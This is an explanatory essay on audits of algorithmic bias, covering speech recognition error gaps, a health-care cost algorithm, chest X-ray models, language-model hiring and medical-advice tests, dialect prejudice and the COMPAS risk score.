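*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds and matched the two sets by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

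The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%, followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%).

The average error rates understate the gap in usable transcripts. If a transcript with a word error rate above 50% is considered unusable, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

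The published standard errors are about half a percentage point. They appear to have been calculated as if every snippet were independent, although the average speaker supplied dozens. Even if the true standard errors were four times as large, chance could not plausibly explain a 16-point gap.

Geography is a more serious problem, because all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. To find out whether dialect mattered, a linguist took 150 snippets and counted features of African American Vernacular English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own pronunciation and grammar. Princeville had the most features per word (0.19), followed by Washington (0.088) and Rochester (0.047). The median error rates fell in the same order, from 38% to 31% to 20%. Rochester's rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, so the software seems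 to have made more errors on a dialect that some Black Americans use more than others. Princeville's interviews were also recorded on cassette in 2004, which may have added to the errors there.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested speech recognition services on word lists read aloud by 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. The average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Because all the speakers came from one region, this suggests that region does not explain the whole gap. But with only four people in each group, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and IBM's service had the same 21% error rate for Black and white speakers. The researchers tested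 the services in 2022, three years before the paper was published.

### Pronunciation or vocabulary

Speech recognition systems at the time of the 2020 audit generally had two parts. An acoustic model matched sounds to possible words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues examined both parts for the cause of the gap.

The researchers first checked vocabulary, since software can't transcribe a word it doesn't have. They collected every word that appeared in each service's transcripts and measured how much of the speakers' vocabulary this covered. Google's list included at least 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those white speakers said, so missing words could not explain the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

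Next, the researchers tested whether the Black speakers' sentences were harder to predict. They used three public language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, because the companies did not publish theirs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable choices a model has for the next word. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so the Black speakers' words were easier for it to predict.

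That average doesn't show how much dialect grammar can raise the perplexity of a single sentence. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor", a phrase from one of the interviews, but only 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers as a group used fewer different words, which lowered their average. Grammar may therefore have caused errors in particular sentences even though it can't explain the overall gap. Dialect features were also much rarer in grammar than in pronunciation, with averages of 0.5 and 3.5 per coded snippet.

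The best evidence comes from 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age both said. The table shows the word error rates for these phrases.

| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Even when Black and white speakers said identical words, the error rates were about twice as high for Black speakers on average. This suggests that the acoustic models handled differences in pronunciation and rhythm poorly. Differences in recording equipment could also have contributed, since the interviews came from two separate collections. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of Black speakers in the training data, but they could not test this because they had no access to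 that data.

Scott and colleagues' results also point to pronunciation. Their speakers all read words in the same short sentence, so grammar could not differ, and many errors involved vowels. For example, some people pronounce "pen" like "pin", and the software may then write the wrong word.

### Current systems

Many newer systems replace the old language model with a large one trained on text that is mostly standard English. This could widen the gap if the model "corrects" dialect into something the speaker did not say. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models, five of them with a large language model. The study used about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts and about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection with speakers from several countries.

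The table gives word error rates for four of the models. The figures by race and sex come from the American recordings, and the figures by accent come from Common Voice.

| Model | Black | White | Men | Women | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
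| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (NVIDIA) | 11.7% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 12.1% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 10.6% |

All nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers, although Whisper large-v3's gap between Black and white speakers was small enough to be due to chance. The large language models did not consistently widen the racial gap. A model with no language model had error rates of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers, which fits the earlier evidence that the main problem is acoustic. The nine models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

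Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but that rate was three times its rate for white speakers. In the 2020 audit, the ratio was less than two. The absolute gap, however, was 16 percentage points in 2020 and is under 6 for Qwen. Some of this apparent progress may come from an easier test, since speech read from a prompt is easier to transcribe than an interview.

A newer model can also be worse for one group while it improves on average. Between Whisper's medium and large-v3 versions, the overall error rate on Common Voice fell from 12.6% to 11.0%, but the rate for Indian accents rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of large-v3's errors on Indian accents were added words. Sometimes it repeated a phrase many times, and sometimes it invented a plausible sentence that a reader would have no reason to suspect. One speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys",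 and the software wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

The direction of the gap between men and women varies between tests. Men had higher error rates in the American recordings, but the two sexes had similar rates on Common Voice. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a test of four US dialects in which the systems did worst on women who spoke minority dialects, whereas the 2020 audit found the highest error rate among Black men.

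### Has the accent gap narrowed?

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of them featuring people who had learned English as a second language. For each set, they subtracted the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent from the highest error rate for any accent. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese compared with American speakers.

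The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the recordings from the British Isles, it began to grow again in the newest systems, and in the last system tested it was back at the average for the whole period. In the other, the model that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

This is good evidence against steady progress, but it doesn't show that the gap stayed the same in the other six sets. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. The systems also came from different developers with different aims. The largest setback occurred between a version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages. In one set, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points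 higher with MMS. A customer who stayed with one company's product would not necessarily have seen such a jump.

Developers can easily overlook these problems. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 English tests in the developers' own reports on these systems, and only 12 addressed a variety of accents at all. Standard American English was always included.

Commercial speech recognition services differ widely in how much less accurate they are for non-native speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that, on private recordings, the error rate was 2.15 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers with ElevenLabs Scribe and 8.04 points higher with AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. Scribe was also the most accurate system overall, so in this case a customer would not have to give up accuracy to get a smaller gap.

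In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two models that accept speech directly had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent tested. The researchers used computer-generated voices, which are clearer than most real recordings and may not reproduce everything that makes an accent hard to transcribe. The result shows that current models can handle several accents about equally well under good conditions.

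Speech disabilities can have a much larger effect. Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had a word error rate of 0.9% for speakers with mild dysarthria and 17.9% for those with moderate dysarthria. AssemblyAI's service and Whisper had nearly the same rates for the moderate group. Results also varied greatly within that group, so a service could work well for one person and be useless to another with a similar diagnosis. People who can't easily type may depend on speech recognition the most.

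Speech recognition has become more accurate since 2020, and the best systems have smaller absolute gaps than the five services in the original audit. But the gap has not closed, and it has not shrunk consistently across systems. None of these newer studies ran the 2020 recordings through the same five companies' current services, which would be the most direct test of the companies' progress.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

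US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. These programs are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. Unlike most auditors, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

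The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found little wrong.

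But equally sick patients can have different healthcare costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients'. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and that distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors also contributed.

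Accurate cost predictions gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the cutoff for automatic selection. At that cutoff, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Black patients were underselected relative to how sick they were, but counting the selected patients by race would not have revealed this. They were about 12% of the hospital's patients and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so they might appear favored.

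### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the bias by simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure does not describe a working algorithm, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, and never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white one.

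The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own on the hospital's data. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
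| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group selected. The patients in that group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A health system that mainly wants to save money has a reason to predict cost, but avoidable cost is a better target than total cost because these programs work mostly by preventing emergencies. Predicting avoidable cost also selected considerably more Black patients than predicting total cost did.

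The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because they tested the fix on existing records, the result shows that it improved the scores, but not that more Black patients received care.

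Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors started from the algorithm's ranking, as police operators do when they review a list of faces, and mostly left it in place.

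Other hospitals may not have the records or staff for such a detailed study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible targets using a small sample. Its developers used health care claims from 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to identify the least biased of the same three targets. The auditor still has to think of a better target to compare.

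### Chest X-rays and the move to a new hospital

Software that diagnoses disease from images usually predicts a suitable target, whether a disease is present. As in face recognition, the gaps between groups are differences in error rates. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of research models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and measured how often the models missed disease in different groups.

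The models' performance differed by age, race and sex in all four tasks tested. The gaps were largest by age, at up to 30 percentage points. For example, the share of enlarged-heart cases that the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or older.

One likely cause is that the models use a patient's group as a shortcut. A network trained only to find disease also learns to recognize age, sex and race from the image. If a disease is rarer in young patients, the network can improve its average accuracy by diagnosing it less readily in patients who look young, but it will then miss more young patients who have it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models that retained more information about patients' groups tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to decide whether an X-ray was normal. This supports the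 shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because a model can retain such information without using it.

The researchers tried several corrections. Some gave more weight to groups with few patients or high error rates, and others trained the network to discard information about the patient's group. On new X-rays from the same hospital, the best of these closed the 20-point gap for enlarged hearts with little loss of overall accuracy. However, models with smaller gaps in missed disease often had larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease.

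The corrections were less dependable at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. In five of 16 combinations of task and patient trait, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much better than fairness, so a hospital can't assume that a model that remains accurate also remains fair.

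A model trained at Stanford was about equally likely to call sick women and sick men healthy. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The two hospitals' data differ greatly, with about 40% of the Boston images having no abnormal finding, compared with 10% at Stanford.

Choosing the models that retained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gaps in Boston. There is less evidence for race than for age or sex because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race.

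Developers can also add computer-generated images of patients and conditions that are rare in their data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, reported that this reduced gaps even on data unlike the training set. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* applies the same idea to chest X-rays. The approach is promising, but Yang and colleagues' findings are a reason to test it again at each hospital that plans to use it.

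Such a test needs many patients. If a model misses disease in about 20% of sick patients, a hospital would need about 1,200 sick patients of each sex for the 95% confidence interval around a 3.2-point gap in miss rates between women and men to exclude zero. A large hospital could collect these cases fairly quickly for a common disease. A small one would probably have to pool its results with other hospitals, and the pooled average could hide a gap that exists at only one of them.

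## Language models that screen job applicants and advise patients

Language models generate text in response to written instructions. Employers use them to screen job applications, and doctors and patients ask them for medical advice. These tasks often have no known correct answer, so auditors mostly use paired tests, in which they change only the name or stated group in a résumé or a patient's case.

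### From fictitious applicants to language models

Economists developed paired tests to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

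In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the later experiment to 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, so each model judged 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

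Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the result. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and *n* the total number of pairs. Then

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names.

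If the model had no overall preference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a preference. However, the test wrongly treats the four pairs for each job as independent. When Gao and colleagues resampled whole job postings instead, the 95% confidence interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points.

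Many decisions can change with the name even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, and favored Black names by 3.01 percentage points. These figures imply that it favored the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and the white-named one in about 1,460.

### Hiring studies with opposite results

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that language models strongly favored white-associated names when screening résumés. They varied 120 first names across résumés and tested three open-source models, according to the University of Washington (2024). Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that white-associated names were favored in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. These percentages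 show how often one group was favored, but not by how much, so they can't be compared with a gap measured in points, such as 2.12 points.

Gao and colleagues found a preference for white and male names only in the oldest model. The table gives their results for five models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a preference for white or male names, and negative numbers mean a preference for Black or female names.

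| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI, 2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women. The largest gender gap was 5.80 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the smaller gaps, including Gemini's race gap and Gemma's gender gap, would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

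Other researchers have found the same reversal. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit that changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and people of color more favorably than white men.

The newest models may show no consistent demographic preference in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the "yes" rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black-named applicants than for white-named ones, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

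Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect a gap by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large gaps but can't exclude small ones in every task.

### Why the direction changes

One explanation is that developers have changed how they train models. The race gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favor of white names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favor of Black names in 2024, and to nearly zero in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected a preference learned from human text and then became more precise. This fits the results, but the researchers had only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training. Size may matter too, since the larger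 Llama 3.3 70B had almost no race gap.

The task also differs between studies. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes Wilson and Caliskan's models as text-embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that a search program can compare documents. These models are not chatbots, and training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers would not necessarily change how they compare documents.

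Rozado (2026) reports that language models chose women more often than equally qualified men in side-by-side comparisons, but the same models gave women and men nearly equal ratings when they saw one résumé at a time. A slight preference can decide a direct comparison between otherwise equal candidates, but a rating scale may be too coarse to show it.

Side-by-side tests also have to account for the order in which candidates are listed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured. If an auditor always listed the man first, this order effect could look like a preference for men. Auditors therefore need to present each pair in both orders or balance the order across the test.

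The wording of a job ad may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which ads in male-dominated fields emphasized leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when evaluating candidates.

### Adding realistic details

A model that passes a simple test may fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and instructions not to discriminate. In the simple test, four open models had race gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

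The gap disappeared when these three models had to explain their reasoning before answering. It returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, they used an older version of Claude because the newer one rejected nearly everyone. All the gaps that appeared with realistic details favored Black and female candidates.

A stricter cutoff can reveal a preference that was already there. Suppose every applicant scores at least 6 out of 10, and a model adds half a point for one group. With a cutoff of 5, the bonus changes no decisions. With a cutoff of 9, it changes the result for everyone in that group who would otherwise have scored between 8.5 and 9.

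The effect of company details is harder to explain. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed those statements. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, so their results don't show whether newer models would pass a test that includes them.

Reading a model's explanations is unlikely to reveal demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

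A more effective remedy was to edit the model's internal state, the numbers it calculates while processing text. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that distinguished Black from white candidates, and another that distinguished women from men. They then moved each state to the midpoint along these directions:

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here v is the original state, u is a direction of length 1, v · u is the state's position along u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make the edit, so an employer using a closed commercial service would have to rely on the developer to make it.

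### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Dialect, like a name, can be a sign of race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) and translations into standard American English. In one pair, the tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked 12 models to predict the writer's traits or job, then compared the probabilities for the two versions. They also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but can differ in topic.

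The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". They linked standard English more strongly with jobs such as professor and psychologist, and the dialect with jobs such as cook and guard. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors indicated that a general bias against nonstandard writing did not explain the results.

In another experiment, Hofmann and colleagues gave the models hypothetical criminal cases in which the defendant's text was the only evidence, and recorded which verdict each model assigned the higher probability. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose text was in the dialect and 62.1% of those whose text was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases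 this way, so the results show a prejudice in the models but don't measure its likely effect on trials.

Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, did not remove this prejudice. The researchers compared GPT-3, trained without such feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, and scored the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the average hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Testing only prompts that named the group would therefore have missed the remaining prejudice.

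Newer models are still biased against African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, and the difference was significant for 14. All 19 also gave them significantly lower ratings for education and professional tone. Dialect is not evidence that someone lacks education, though an employer might reasonably prefer a formal tone in a cover letter.

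In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested were more likely to continue dialect text in standard English than in dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a larger dialect bias when models compared two versions than when they rated each separately.

These results are consistent with the hiring studies in which newer models favored Black names, because developers can train a model to treat an obvious sign of race carefully without changing its response to dialect. Most applicants write their résumés in standard English, so dialect is more likely to appear in interview transcripts, written answers and social media posts.

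### Medical advice

In paired tests of medical advice, the auditor has to decide which answers should differ before treating a difference as bias, because a patient's demographic group can be a good reason for different care. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy in a woman with abdominal pain but not in most men.

In the largest test described here, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones.

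*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

The Mount Sinai researchers kept the clinical details the same and checked the recommendations against clinical standards, with expert feedback, to separate justified from unjustified differences. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. Recommending more care was not necessarily better, since an unnecessary procedure can injure a patient and an unneeded psychiatric referral can be stigmatizing.

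Another approach is to have people judge whether each pair of cases should get the same answer. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders decided that 91% of the paired questions should. For the other 9%, giving both patients the same answer could be a mistake.

When a model invents patients, for example to train medical students, some differences between groups are correct because some diseases are more common in one group than another. The invented cases therefore have to be judged against real disease rates. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 of them with US statistics. For 14 of 18 conditions, OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented the share of at least one racial group by more than 20%.

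The evidence of racial bias in pain treatment is weaker. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on 56 cases, varying race and sex by either stating them directly or changing the name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a 10-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the smaller of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

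The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model configuration and 93% from another. A hospital could therefore change its patients' treatment considerably by switching models, even if neither model discriminated.

These results can be compatible with Mount Sinai's, because Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while Mount Sinai's researchers also varied income, housing and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. Young and Matthews also used different models and tasks from Mount Sinai's researchers, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

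### Random changes in the answer

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this, so auditors need to repeat some prompts unchanged. If changing "man" to "woman" alters 12% of answers and repeating the prompt unchanged alters 9%, most of the changes may be unrelated to gender.

In an earlier triage study by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Another study they cite found that repeating the same prompt changed 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions across six models. The studies used different models and tasks, but the overlap between these ranges shows why the effect of a gender swap is hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change when nothing in the prompt does. The hiring gap is less vulnerable to this problem because random changes should favor each group about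 equally often.

### What a name signals, and what happens after the answer

Many names suggest social class as well as race, and because names go in and out of fashion, they can also suggest age. If a model rates Emily above Lakisha, the difference may reflect any of the three. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same age, but their names could still suggest different class backgrounds. Comparing several white names with different class associations would help separate the effect of class from that of race.

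Stating a person's race directly avoids this confusion but makes the purpose of the test more obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the prompts they had received earlier and asked what the prompts were for. The models identified 89% of the obvious tests as checks for bias or fairness, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They might not have recognized the purpose when making the original decisions. Neither the obvious nor the disguised tests found a significant racial gap, so recognition alone probably did not hide a large one.

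The effect of a gap in a model's answers on who gets hired also depends on how recruiters use those answers. Suppose a model advances 50% of white applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants. If recruiters see only the applicants it advances, 20 more in every 1,000 Black applicants are rejected before a person reads their résumé. If recruiters read every application, they may correct the difference, ignore it or make it larger. Commercial screening products, including the Workday software at issue in a US lawsuit, may also behave differently from a general model with a short prompt.

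Medical advice likewise affects patients only if someone acts on it. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but a doctor might more readily reject an unusual recommendation from a chatbot. To measure how much a model's recommendations change decisions, a hospital or employer could randomly withhold them from some staff and compare the two sets of staff's final decisions for each demographic group.

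## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices

When deciding whom to release before trial, many US courts use predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime. An auditor testing these predictions has to wait, sometimes for years, and then rely on what police recorded, whereas an auditor of face recognition knows the right answers in advance. The best-known dispute about such predictions concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score from Northpointe (now Equivant). The two sides used the same data but disagreed about what makes a score fair.

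### ProPublica's error rates

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they entered jail. The software then rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend. A false positive is therefore a defendant with a medium or high score and no new arrest. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

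| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision (share of medium and high scores followed by a new arrest) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the risk score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

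Some critics objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending set the cutoff too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the relative gap grew, and the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants. Differences in criminal history do not explain the whole gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) compared defendants who did not reoffend, adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

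### The company's reply and a mistake in the data

Northpointe answered that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both races, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended. Other researchers defended COMPAS with a related criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova checked this for each score from 1 to 10 and found it approximately true for Black and white defendants.

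Women with high COMPAS scores reoffended less often than men with high scores. In ProPublica's analysis, 47.5% of these women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. By the standard of Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, the score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

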